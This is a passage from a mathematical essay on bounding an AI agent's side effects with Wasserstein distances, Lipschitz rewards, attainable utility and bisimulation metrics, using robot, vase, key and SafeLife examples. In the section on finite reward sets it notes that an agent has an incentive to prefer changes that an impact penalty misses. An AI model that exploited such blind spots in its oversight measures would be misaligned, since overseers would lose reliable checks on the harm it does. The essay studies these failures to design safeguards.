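With λ = 1/r, the expression in braces is the middle term of the ramp bound, so the bound with the best ramp is exact until the final step, which replaces the ramp with a whole neighbourhood. For the fire door, the best r is about 0.32 metres and the worst case is 3.2%. A robot can reach this figure by pushing the box into the zone whenever the box starts within 32 centimetres of it, and otherwise leaving the box alone. In general, the worst distribution comes from moving the nearest probability into A until the budget δ is used up. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced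 Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the formula to several budgets with separate costs, which would let a verifier, for example, limit how far objects move separately from how much the temperature changes.

A verifier who has a coupling can often do better. If the coupling pairs a baseline state x with a state y in A, then either x is within r of A or the two states are more than r apart. Hence

$$P(A) \le Q(A^r) + \Pr\big(d(x,y) > r\big).$$

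Markov's inequality, which Gibbs and Su apply in a similar proof, bounds the last term by the coupling's cost divided by r, but the term may be much smaller. For example, if the robot shifts every box by exactly 5 millimetres, the last term is zero at r = 0.005 metres. The robot then blocks the door with probability at most 0.0005, about one-ninetieth of the bound in the table.

### Bounded rewards have the opposite weakness

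If we limit the size of rewards instead of their slope, the class includes thresholds again. The two classes are related through the 0–1 metric, under which any two different states are at distance 1. Under this metric, a reward is 1-Lipschitz if and only if its values span a range of at most 1. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't affect the change in its expectation, so we can shift every such reward into the interval from 0 to 1. The largest change in expectation over rewards in that interval is the total variation distance, so total variation equals W₁ under the 0–1 metric. In terms of couplings, it is the smallest amount of probability that has to move, regardless of how far.

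For any other metric on a finite space, let d_min be the smallest distance between two different states and D the largest distance, or diameter. Every move covers at least d_min and at most D. Taking the best coupling on each side gives an inequality that Gibbs and Su prove in this way:

$$d_{\min} \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \;\le\; W_1(P,Q) \;\le\; D \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

In the corridor with marks A, B and C, the total variation distance was 0.3, the smallest separation was 1 metre and the diameter D was 3 metres, so W₁ had to lie between 0.3 and 0.9. It was 0.9 because an optimal plan moved all 0.3 of the probability from one end to the other. *Drawing with Distance* (Jacobs, 2024) shows that D need only be the largest distance between a state possible under one distribution and a state possible under the other, so remote states that neither distribution reaches don't weaken the bound.

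The left-hand inequality implies that the probability of any event, including a threshold event, changes by at most W₁/d_min. Unlike the ramp bound, this bound depends on how finely the model divides the world. If W₁ is 0.005 metres, the bound is 0.005 on a 1-metre grid, 0.5 on a 1-centimetre grid, and 5 on a 1-millimetre grid. The last is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1.

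Total variation distance understates a change that is unlikely but very large. In an example that Gibbs and Su take from Dudley, a distribution puts probability 1/n on a point n units away and the rest at zero. Suppose a robot has a one in a thousand chance of carrying the box a kilometre away and otherwise leaves it alone. The total variation distance is 0.001, but W₁ is 1 metre, the same as for moving the box a metre every time. A reward that falls by 1 per metre loses 1 in expectation, a thousand times the total variation distance.

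At the other extreme, the box that is certain to move by a centimetre already gives the maximum total variation distance. In a detailed model of the physical world, almost anything a robot does makes some tiny change nearly certain, so its total variation distance from inaction will usually be close to 1. This is a strong reason to prefer W₁ despite its trouble with thresholds. The two bounds can also be combined, so that a reward with values between 0 and 1 and Lipschitz constant L changes by at most the smaller of TV and L · W₁. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) describes the bounded-Lipschitz metric, which results from limiting both the size and slope of the functions considered and is never larger than W₁.

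### Blind spots of a finite set of rewards

A designer might try to avoid both limits by choosing or sampling a finite list of rewards. With few rewards and many states, some changes are then invisible. Let there be n states and k rewards R₁, …, R_k, and look for a change Δ in the state probabilities that satisfies

$$\sum_x \Delta(x) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_x \Delta(x)\, R_i(x) = 0 \;\text{ for every } i.$$

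These are k + 1 linear equations in n unknowns, so if k is less than n − 1, they have a nonzero solution Δ. If the baseline gives every state positive probability, adding a small multiple of Δ to it produces another valid distribution, and every reward on the list has the same expectation under both.

The corridor shows this with three states and one reward, which is 0 at A, 1 at B and 3 at C. Suppose the robot changes the distribution over A, B and C from the baseline (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The expected reward is 1.2 in both cases, so the measured impact is zero. But the box is now at B half as often, and someone whose reward is 1 when it is there and 0 otherwise loses 0.3 in expectation. The W₁ distance between the two distributions is 0.4. With a million states and 30 rewards, the changes that leave every expected reward the same form a space of at least 999,969 dimensions.

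The same counting applies to attainable utilities, since each of these also assigns a number to every state. Experiments have still gone well with very few. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used a single auxiliary reward in SafeLife, a set of randomly generated worlds with many opportunities for side effects. The reward came from a neural network that had learned to compress observations from random exploration into one number. In one example, the paper contrasts an agent that pursued only the task reward and destroyed fragile green cells with an agent that also preserved its ability to earn the auxiliary reward. Such results suggest that typical side effects affect many goals at once. A guarantee also has to cover atypical ones, and an agent that maximises its task reward minus a penalty has an incentive to prefer changes that the penalty misses.

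A longer list helps only if its rewards are varied enough. Relative reachability, as Turner and colleagues describe it, uses one auxiliary reward for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Each reward's expectation is the probability of its state, so any change in the state distribution changes at least one expectation. But the largest change can be misleadingly small. If the baseline is uniform over a million states and the agent confines the world to half of them, each expectation changes by only one millionth, although the total variation distance is 0.5. The number of sampled rewards needed to come close to covering the Lipschitz class depends on the number of state dimensions.

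Even an infinite set of utility functions can fail to penalize any action. In an online discussion of attainable utility preservation, one critic imagined a world where nobody can repair broken vases or flowerpots. Each utility function in the critic's infinite set weighs intact vases against intact flowerpots in a different proportion, and all of them give 0 once both are broken. If both are already broken when the agent starts, no action incurs a penalty. Turner agreed, but saw informal reasons to expect that many finite sets would work in the real world. The class of 1-Lipschitz rewards avoids this problem because, on a finite space, it contains a scaled-down copy of every reward. W₁ is therefore zero only if P and Q are the same.

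### Why continuous spaces need a limit on slope

On a continuous space, a reward can be very large at a single point and zero everywhere else. If the box's position under the baseline is distributed smoothly over the floor, a reward of c for one exact position has a baseline expectation of zero. A robot that always puts the box there raises the expectation to c. No amount of sampling from the baseline would reveal this reward.

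Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) met the same difficulty in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They define a distance between a learned reward and the true one, calculated over a chosen "coverage" distribution of transitions, and want it to bound the regret, which is the true reward an agent loses by optimising the learned reward instead. In a continuous space, the best policy may visit only transitions that have probability zero under the coverage distribution. The learned reward can then be arbitrarily wrong on those transitions without affecting the distance. They therefore assume that rewards are Lipschitz, so that a large error at one point implies errors throughout a neighbourhood, which can have positive probability under the coverage distribution.

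Their key lemma resembles the easy half of duality. For an L-Lipschitz function f, distributions μ and ν, and any α ≥ 1,

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[|f|] \le \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_\nu[|f|] + L\, W_\alpha(\mu, \nu).$$

Here W_α is a relaxed Wasserstein distance, in which a transport plan may use up to α times the probability that ν gives to each state. With α = 1, this is the ordinary W₁. If μ is uniform over a quarter of a room and ν is uniform over the whole room, no probability has to move when α = 4, so the bound is four times the expectation under ν. The second term is needed when multiplying ν by α is not enough to cover μ, for example when μ is concentrated on a single point. This term is useful only if L is finite.

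### Are human values Lipschitz?

Most tiny physical changes make almost no difference to anyone, which is the main reason to think that human values are roughly Lipschitz. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the true reward as a function that gives nearby outcomes similar rewards and is close to zero for most outcomes, with a few steep spikes up or down. This illustration isn't evidence about people. The paper's formal model assumes only that the true reward lies between −1 and 1, which supports a bound of 2 · TV but no bound in terms of W₁. Even a continuous spike can need a large Lipschitz constant, since a reward that rises by 1 within a distance w needs a constant of at least 1/w.

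Thresholds are the main reason for doubt. Some are less sharp than they look. Breaking a vase is a sudden loss, but the fragments end up far from where they were, so the physical state also changes a lot. The difficult cases are conventions such as a signature, a deadline or a line on the floor, where people attach great importance to a minute physical difference. A designer can lengthen the ground distance across a known line of this kind, or treat it separately with a ramp. Suppose the true value is an L-Lipschitz reward minus a penalty c whenever event A occurs. Adding the two bounds shows that the agent lowers its expected value by at most

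$$L \cdot W_1 + c\,\Big[\,Q(A^r) - Q(A) + \frac{W_1}{r}\Big].$$

For the fire door, with L = 1 per metre, c = 10 and r = 0.2 metres, this is 0.005 + 0.45 = 0.455, almost all of it from the threshold. Each additional threshold adds another such term, but someone has to list the thresholds, and a guarantee over a whole class of rewards was appealing largely because it avoided such lists.

Physical dynamics can also make an action's long-run value jump. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that this value may have no Lipschitz constant if the reward or the dynamics are discontinuous, as with grazing contacts. A robot arm that brushes a vase and one that just misses it are in nearly identical states, but a second later the brushed vase is on the floor. A verifier who compares state distributions before the fall will find a small W₁ and miss the damage. The paper reports that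 such jumps were not a substantial limitation in practice, since these values usually stay within a narrow range over a small neighbourhood. That may be enough for training a policy, but a guarantee must also hold in the exceptional states.

### When nobody knows L

Even if human values are Lipschitz, nobody knows their Lipschitz constant L. Suppose a verifier has proved that W₁ is at most 0.005 metres, and that the true reward has a range of 1. If L is 2 per metre, the agent can lower the expected reward by at most 0.01. If L is 20, the limit is 0.1. If L is 200 or more, the proof guarantees nothing, because the expected reward can't fall by more than its range of 1.

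If people are asked to rate pairs of states, the steepest slope in their answers is only a lower bound on L, since the sample may miss a steeper pair. An L that is too low makes the agent look safer than it is. A designer can add a safety margin, but to keep the same bound, assuming an L ten times higher means requiring a W₁ ten times lower, and a large enough margin prevents the robot from moving the box.

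Some comparisons between agents do not need L. If one agent's bound on W₁ is a tenth of another's, its guarantee is ten times stronger for every Lipschitz reward, although the agent with the weaker guarantee may still do less harm. For any fixed L, the possible loss goes to zero as W₁ does. Gleave and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, regret similarly goes to zero as the distance between the two rewards does, whatever the value of L. But such limits do not show how small W₁ must be for an agent to be safe to run.

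## From reward received to reward still attainable

An agent can leave the present reward almost unchanged and still do lasting harm. Suppose a key lies beside a drain, 3 metres from its hook, and a robot knocks the key into the drain, moving it 0.1 metres. If the ground metric d is the distance in metres between positions of the key, no 1-Lipschitz reward changes by more than 0.1 at that moment. But nobody can get the key out to hang it up later.

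A guarantee can therefore cover the reward at one time, the discounted reward collected over time, or the best discounted reward someone could still obtain from the state the agent leaves behind. For the reward at time t, the worst change over 1-Lipschitz rewards is W₁(P_t, Q_t), where P_t and Q_t are the state distributions with the agent and under the baseline. Collected reward depends on the distributions at all times, and attainable reward can vary much more steeply from state to state than the reward itself.

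### Reward collected over time

The occupancy distribution is the discounted share of time that the world spends in each state:

$$\bar P = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P_t.$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected total discounted reward is the expected reward under this distribution divided by 1 − γ, an identity that Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use to study errors in learned models. Write J_P(R) for this total with the agent and J_Q(R) for the total under the baseline. Applying Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality to the two occupancy distributions gives

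$$\sup_{R \text{ 1-Lipschitz}} |J_P(R) - J_Q(R)| = \frac{W_1(\bar P, \bar Q)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If a robot moves a box by 1 metre at the start and the box stays there, the occupancy distributions are 1 metre apart. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward can change by 100, the same as losing 1 at every step.

Occupancy distributions ignore the order of events. Suppose a box alternates between two marks 1 metre apart, and the robot changes which mark it starts at. The box is then always a metre from where it would have been, but the share of time it spends at each mark hardly changes. With γ = 0.99, the share falls from 0.5025 to 0.4975 at one mark and rises from 0.4975 to 0.5025 at the other. The distance between the occupancy distributions is 0.005, and the total reward changes by at most 0.5.

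This is correct for a reward that stays the same at every step. Someone who needs the box at the first mark on even steps and at the second on odd steps could lose 100. If a different 1-Lipschitz reward may apply at each step, the worst change in the total is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, W_1(P_t, Q_t),$$

because each term can reach its own maximum independently. People have appointments and deadlines, so this larger number is often the safer one to limit.

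A verifier can also bound the distance between occupancy distributions by looking at single steps. Let B be the operation that takes a distribution, advances it one step under the agent's policy, and mixes the result, with weight γ, with the starting distribution, with weight 1 − γ. The agent's occupancy distribution satisfies B(P̄) = P̄. Suppose that, from any given state, one step with the agent leads to a distribution within ε of the one that a baseline step leads to. Suppose also that a step under the agent's policy multiplies the distance between two distributions by at most η, with γη < 1. Then

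$$\begin{aligned}
W_1(\bar P, \bar Q) &\le W_1(B\bar P, B\bar Q) + W_1(B\bar Q, \bar Q) \\
&\le \gamma\eta\, W_1(\bar P, \bar Q) + \gamma\varepsilon,
\end{aligned}$$

so W₁(P̄, Q̄) ≤ γε/(1 − γη). Fan and Ramadge use the same contraction argument to compare a real system with a learned model. If the robot nudges an object by 1 millimetre per step and η = 1, the bound is 0.099 metres, and the total reward changes by at most 9.9. The nudges reach this figure if they all go in the same direction.

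### Reward still attainable

For a reward R, let V*_R(s) be the attainable utility of state s, the best expected discounted reward that any policy can obtain from there. It satisfies

$$V^*_R(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V^*_R(s')\big],$$

where the transition law T(· | s, a) gives the probabilities of the next state after action a. The maximum ranges over the actions of whoever acts next, who may be a person.

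Since V*_R assigns a number to every state, duality applies to it as it does to a reward. Let P and Q be the state distributions when the agent stops, and let L_V be the Lipschitz constant of V*_R. Then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[V^*_R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[V^*_R]\big| \le L_V \, W_1(P, Q).$$

This inequality links the Wasserstein distance to attainable utility preservation. When rewards depend only on the current state, each auxiliary reward adds at most γ · L_V · W₁(T(· | s, a), T(· | s, ∅)) to that method's penalty for action a, where ∅ is the no-op. If the same L_V holds for a whole class of rewards, a single distance bounds the contribution of every reward in the class.

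### How steep attainable utility can be

Suppose every action's transition law is K-Lipschitz:

$$W_1\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \le K\, d(s, s').$$

If the agent takes the same action in two nearby states, the distance between the resulting states is then at most K times the original distance, when random outcomes are paired to keep that distance as small as possible. K is 1 if objects stay where people put them, and larger if small differences grow, as when one object balances and another falls.

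To find L_V, start with V₀ = 0 and calculate V*_R by repeated updates:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}_{T(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V_n].$$

If V_n is L_n-Lipschitz, the expectation for each action differs between s and s′ by at most L_n K d(s, s′). The maximum over actions cannot differ by more than the largest of these differences. Since R is 1-Lipschitz, V_{n+1} has constant at most 1 + γK L_n. Repeating this gives the sum 1 + γK + (γK)² + …, and if γK < 1,

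$$L_V \le \frac{1}{1 - \gamma K}.$$

Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, state this result for rewards with any Lipschitz constant L_r, which replaces the 1 in the numerator. The bound is very sensitive to K when γ is close to 1:

| K | Bound on L_V with γ = 0.99 | Change allowed by W₁ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 |
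| 1.005 | 198 | 0.99 |
| 1.01 | 10,000 | 50 |

The factor of 100 at K = 1 is only the value of a permanent difference of 1 per step. The factor rises to 10,000 when differences grow by 1% at each step, and a verifier would have to know K to within a fraction of a percent to rule out that growth.

No smaller constant works in general. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) gives an example with states between −1 and 1 and a single action, which multiplies the state by K and clips the result to that range. With reward R(s) = s, the slope of the value at s = 0 is exactly 1/(1 − γK) when γK < 1, and infinite otherwise. For K = 1.15, it is 7.27 when γ = 0.75 and infinite when γ = 0.9. Maran and colleagues consider the usual condition for Lipschitz values very demanding. Designers usually choose γ close to 1, so the condition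 nearly requires K < 1, which would mean that all states converge exponentially under the same actions.

Fan and Ramadge calculate that for an object with a position and a velocity, the growth factor K approaches 1 as the time step shrinks, so γK eventually falls below 1 if γ per step is fixed. But the guarantee then covers fewer seconds as the steps get shorter. If γ = e^{−ρΔ} and K = e^{gΔ} for a step of Δ seconds, the condition γK < 1 becomes g < ρ. Differences must then grow more slowly than the discount shrinks them, whatever the length of the step.

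A fixed time limit avoids the condition. *Adaptive Discretization for Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) shows that, for 1-Lipschitz rewards, the optimal value with a limited number of steps left has a Lipschitz constant of the form 1 + K + K² + …. The constant is always finite, but with K = 1.1 it grows from about 16 for 10 steps to about 138,000 for 100.

People may also fail to act optimally after the agent stops, and the value of a fixed policy depends on how sharply that policy reacts to the state. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the growth factor is K_s + L_π K_a, where K_s and K_a measure how sensitive the next state is to the present state and to the action, and L_π is the slope of the policy. A driver who brakes only when a sign is visible has a large L_π, so a robot that shifts the sign slightly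 can cause a large loss. Optimal values do not depend on L_π, because an optimal driver could take the same action in both states.

### When differences grow faster than the discount

One might expect Lipschitz rewards and Lipschitz dynamics to produce Lipschitz values. Wang and Blanchet (2026), in *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a simple counterexample. The state x lies between 0 and 1, and the only action moves it to min(2x, 1), so K = 2. In one case of their example, γ = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and the reward is

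$$R(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le 1/2, \\ \sqrt{x} - \sqrt{1/2} & \text{if } x > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

This reward has no jump, and its slope never exceeds 0.71. The value function is V*(x) = √x, since for x ≤ 1/2 the next state has value √(2x), and discounting brings this back to √x. Its slope is infinite at zero. A world that starts at exactly 0 stays there and earns nothing, while one that starts at 0.0001 doubles until it reaches the rewarding region, and has value 0.01. The difference in value is 100 times the distance between the two starting states, and this ratio grows without limit as the second state approaches zero.

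The square root is still continuous, and on a bounded space a weaker guarantee of this kind always holds. Let D be the largest distance between two states, and let s and s′ be x apart. Someone in s′ can simulate the best behaviour from s and copy its actions. With the best pairing of random outcomes, the expected distance between the two histories after t steps is at most Kᵗx, and it never exceeds D. Hence

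$$|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \min(K^t x,\, D).$$

Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, bound a sum of this form for a fixed policy. For γK > 1 their result is

$$|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{\ln K}{\ln(\gamma K)} \, D^{1-\beta} x^{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln K},$$

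and the copying argument extends it to optimal values. Functions with a bound of this shape are Hölder continuous with exponent β. When β is less than 1, xᵝ shrinks more slowly than x. The power also carries over to distributions. The average of xᵝ over a coupling is at most the average of x raised to the power β, because xᵝ is concave, so W₁ can replace x in the bound.

For γ = 0.99 and K = 1.1, the exponent is about 0.105. On a space 1 metre across, W₁ = 0.01 gives a factor of 0.01^0.105 ≈ 0.62. This factor is the discount weight that remains once the difference has grown to fill the space. Growing from 1 centimetre to 1 metre at 10% per step takes about 48 steps, and 0.99⁴⁸ ≈ 0.62. The full bound is 69, compared with a maximum possible change of 100. To reduce the factor to 0.1, the agent would have to keep W₁ below about 0.3 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom.

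A better proof could not tighten the bound. In the square-root example, β is exactly 1/2, and Harder and Peitz construct a continuous-time system that reaches their continuous-time bound. To get a useful result for such a world, a verifier needs to know more than K.

### Robustness and noise limit the slope

Wang and Blanchet show that planning for errors in the model can make values Lipschitz again. In one of their formulations, an adversary replaces each next-state distribution with the worst one within Wasserstein distance δ. The robust value is the highest total reward a policy can guarantee against this adversary.

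The adversary's choices from two nearby states overlap. If the states are x apart, everything the adversary can do from one of them is possible from the other with a budget of δ + Kx. Raising the budget from δ to δ + Kx lowers a nonnegative value of at most H by no more than HKx/δ. For 1-Lipschitz rewards shifted to lie between 0 and D, H is D/(1 − γ), so their argument with W₁ gives the robust value a Lipschitz constant of at most

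$$1 + \frac{K D}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}.$$

With D = 1 metre, K = 1.1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 1 centimetre, the robust value changes by at most about 11,000 × W₁. At W₁ = 0.0001 metres this bound is 1.1, whereas the Hölder bound on the ordinary value is 42. At W₁ = 0.01 metres the robust bound is 110, which is too large to be informative.

The two bounds concern different quantities. The robust bound limits the change in what people could be sure of obtaining despite model errors. If a strong adversary could ruin every plan, this guaranteed value would be low everywhere, and an agent could destroy real opportunities without changing it much. The bound also depends on the type of robustness, because an adversary limited by Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot change a deterministic prediction, so the square-root example still has an infinite slope.

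Random disturbances in the world itself have a similar smoothing effect. Harder and Peitz discuss the map x → 4x(1 − x), for which the value of the reward R(x) = x is nowhere differentiable when γ is at least 1/2. They prove that adding Gaussian noise at every step makes values differentiable when the dynamics and the reward are well-behaved. Their gradient formula allows slopes of order 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so it bounds the slope only weakly when the noise is small.

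### Bisimulation metrics

One can choose a distance under which the slope of V*_R is at most 1, instead of bounding the slope under a given distance. Researchers in reinforcement learning have done this for a single known reward, to merge states that behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group of bisimilar states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) observe in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* that a tiny change in one probability can break this equivalence, so they replace it with a distance.

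Their companion paper, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), defines the distance by

$$d_R(s,s') = \max_a \Big( |R(s,a) - R(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_1^{d_R}\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big),$$

where the superscript names the ground metric of the Wasserstein distance. The definition is circular, but repeated substitution settles on one answer, because each round multiplies any remaining error by at most γ. States are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar. The paper proves that V*_R is 1-Lipschitz under d_R, so the Wasserstein distance under d_R bounds the change in attainable utility directly, with no condition on γK.

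These distances grow as the discount factor γ approaches 1. In the paper's worked example, the state is a number between 0 and 1. One action earns a reward equal to that number and leaves the state unchanged, and the other earns 1 minus the number and redraws the state at random. The bisimulation distance between states x and y is |x − y|/(1 − γ). *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) extends the value bounds to undiscounted total reward, where the total is finite, and to long-run average reward.

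A bisimulation metric does not suit an unknown reward. If R depends only on where a box is, and a vase never gets in the way, then states that differ only in whether the vase is broken are at distance zero, so an agent could break the vase without any measured impact.

### A distance for the whole reward class

The construction extends to every 1-Lipschitz reward if the ground distance takes the place of the difference in reward. On a finite state space, let d′ be the solution of

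$$d'(s,s') = d(s,s') + \gamma \max_a W_1^{d'}\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, T(\cdot \mid s',a)\big).$$

The equation for d′ has exactly one solution. Let F(h) be its right-hand side with h in place of d′. If h changes by at most ε for every pair of states, its expected value under every coupling changes by at most ε, so F(h) changes by at most γε. By the contraction mapping theorem, repeatedly applying F converges to the unique solution from any starting point. Starting from zero, each application gives a distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so the limit has both properties.

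Every optimal value function is 1-Lipschitz under d′. The proof follows that of Ferns and colleagues. V₀ = 0 has this property. If V_n has it, then for any reward R that is 1-Lipschitz under the original d,

$$\begin{aligned}
|V_{n+1}(s) - V_{n+1}(s')| &\le |R(s) - R(s')| + \gamma \max_a \big|\mathbb{E}_{T(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V_n] - \mathbb{E}_{T(\cdot \mid s',a)}[V_n]\big| \\
&\le d(s,s') + \gamma \max_a W_1^{d'}\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a), T(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) = d'(s,s').
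\end{aligned}$$

The property survives in the limit, so it holds for V*_R. For every such reward at once,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[V^*_R] - \mathbb{E}_Q[V^*_R]\big| \le W_1^{d'}(P, Q).$$

The drawback of d′ is that it makes distances larger. If some action leaves every state unchanged, then d′ is at least d/(1 − γ), a hundredfold increase for γ = 0.99. It never exceeds D/(1 − γ), and when γK < 1 it never exceeds d/(1 − γK). It can be far below these upper limits, because K is set by the worst pair of states in the world, while d′ is computed for each pair separately.

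For the key, let there be three states: on the hook, beside the drain and in the drain, at positions 3, 0 and −0.1 metres along a line. People can leave the key alone, hang it up or put it down beside the drain, but none of these actions moves a key that is in the drain. Hanging it up turns a difference of 0.1 metres into one of 3.1, so K = 31 and the formula 1/(1 − γK) does not apply. The new distance still works:

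| Pair of states | d | d′ with γ = 0.99 | Largest change in attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the drain, in the drain | 0.1 | 307 | 307 |
| On the hook, in the drain | 3.1 | 310 | 310 |
| On the hook, beside the drain | 3 | 300 | 3 |

Knocking the key into the drain now counts as a very large change, as it should. But so does taking the key off its hook, which anyone can undo in one step. This is because d′ compares what happens when people take the same action in both states, and if they leave the key alone, the difference lasts forever.

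A variant lets people act differently in the two states. It matches each action in one state with the action in the other that leads to the closest outcome, then takes the worst case over the first action and over which state goes first. Since someone in the second state can choose the matching action, the same proof shows that optimal values are 1-Lipschitz, provided rewards depend only on the state. The variant gives 307, 310 and 3 for the three pairs, which is exact here. It resembles distances based on the effort of undoing a change.

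The smallest distance between s and s′ that bounds |V*_R(s) − V*_R(s′)| for every reward R in the class is the largest value of that difference over the class. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) defines a related distance for one reward, the largest difference in value between two states over all policies and first actions. On a finite space, only finitely many policies matter. Searching over rewards is harder because each V*_R is itself a maximum over policies, so the search has to maximise the difference between two maxima.

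Computing distances between all pairs of states is slow. Ferns and colleagues' algorithm for the single-reward metric takes a number of operations that grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) gives a faster method for worlds without actions, including any world where people follow a fixed policy. Its equation allows any ground cost and is the same as the equation for d′ when there are no actions.

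A verifier can check an upper bound on d′ without solving the equation. Someone else can propose a table of distances h and a coupling for each pair of states and each action. If h(s, s′) is at least d(s, s′) plus γ times the coupling's cost under h for every pair and action, then F(h) ≤ h. Applying F repeatedly can only lower the table, and it converges to d′, so h is an upper bound on d′. A coupling of P and Q with cost c under h then proves that no attainable utility in the class changes by more than c. The table has about half a million pairs to check for a thousand states, and about half a trillion for a million states.

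## Choosing the distance between states

Every bound so far depends on the ground metric d, and someone has to choose it. Suppose a robot can finish a task in two ways. Plan A pushes a box 3 metres from its place. Plan B leaves the box alone but breaks a vase. Let b be the position of the box in metres and v the condition of the vase, and define

$$d(s, s') = |b - b'| + w \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \ne v'],$$

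where the last factor is 1 if the vase is whole in one state and broken in the other, and 0 otherwise. Nothing changes under inaction, and both plans have certain outcomes, so the impact of each plan is the distance from its outcome to the baseline state.

| Vase weight w | Impact of plan A | Impact of plan B | Plans within a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Both |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | Only A |

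Both rows have the same robot and room but different reward classes. With w = 1, a 1-Lipschitz reward can fall by at most 1 when the vase breaks, the same limit as when the box moves a metre. Choosing w therefore means deciding how much anyone could mind a broken vase, compared with the box moving a metre.

### Units and wrong weights

The scale of the distances, such as metres or centimetres, does not affect the bound as long as the Lipschitz constant L changes with it. If we double every distance, the Wasserstein-1 distance W₁ doubles. Each reward's Lipschitz constant halves, because the same difference in reward is now spread over twice the distance, so the bound L · W₁ stays the same. But a designer who doubles the distances and still admits all 1-Lipschitz rewards allows rewards that are twice as steep as before. The 1-Lipschitz condition therefore has a definite meaning only once the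 unit of distance is fixed, and choosing that unit amounts to choosing L.

The ratios between distances do matter. Suppose the owner of the vase loses 10 if it breaks and 1 for every metre the box moves. Under the metric with w = 1, this reward has a Lipschitz constant of 10. The bound on the owner's loss is 10 for plan B, which is exact, and 30 for plan A, which is ten times the actual loss. With w = 10, the constant is 1 and both bounds are exact. If L is right, a poor choice of weights makes the bound loose but not false.

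If L is a guess, wrong weights can make the guarantee too weak. Let d* be the distance the designer should have used, and suppose d* is at most κ times d for every pair of states. Then W₁ under d* is at most κ times W₁ under d, because switching from d to d* multiplies the expected distance under any coupling by at most κ. Using w = 1 where 10 was right gives κ = 10, so a tenfold safety margin covers the mistake. Leaving the vase out makes κ infinite, so no finite margin is large enough.

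One way to set the distances is to start from a list F of rewards that people might have and define

$$d_F(x, y) = \max_{R \in F} |R(x) - R(y)|.$$

d_F is the smallest distance under which every reward on the list is 1-Lipschitz, so W₁ under d_F bounds the impact on all of them. Suppose one person cares only about the vase and loses 10 if it breaks, and another cares only about the box and loses 1 for each metre it moves. Breaking the vase and moving the box 3 metres then gives a distance of 10, the larger of the two losses. The weighted sum gives 13, which also covers a person who cares about both. The bound under d_F also holds for many rewards that are not on the list, including any average of the listed ones.

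### Weighted features

A larger world needs more than two features. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing it with millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time luminosity at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A powerful AI could hardly reshape the world without disturbing some of them. The designer has to leave out quantities that depend directly on whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption.

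Their penalty for this description is the largest change in the probability of any one combination of values. With a billion quantities there are so many combinations that each may have a minute probability both with the AI and without it, and the penalty can then be minute even after a drastic change. It also treats a slight rise in air pressure like a large one once they fall into different bins. A weighted distance

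$$d(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, |\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(y)|,$$

where φᵢ is the value of the i-th quantity, avoids both problems, since the cost grows with the size of the change. In return, the designer has to supply a weight for every quantity, and any feature of the world that none of the quantities reflects has weight zero.

### SafeLife's earth mover's score

SafeLife, the set of test worlds mentioned earlier, already uses a Wasserstein distance to score side effects. Its worlds follow Conway's Game of Life. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. The agent earns rewards for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. Its reward does not depend on the green patterns already there, many of which are fragile.

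Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, compare each world with a copy in which the agent never acted. Because some worlds contain random or chaotic patterns, they do not compare single final states. They let both copies run on after the end of the episode, collect 1,000 states from each, and calculate the share ρ(x) of these states in which location x holds a green cell. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two sets of densities, which is the cheapest way of turning one into the other by moving density across the 26 by 26 grid. The cost of moving a unit of density from x to y is

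$$\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{1}{5}\,\lVert x - y \rVert_1\big),$$

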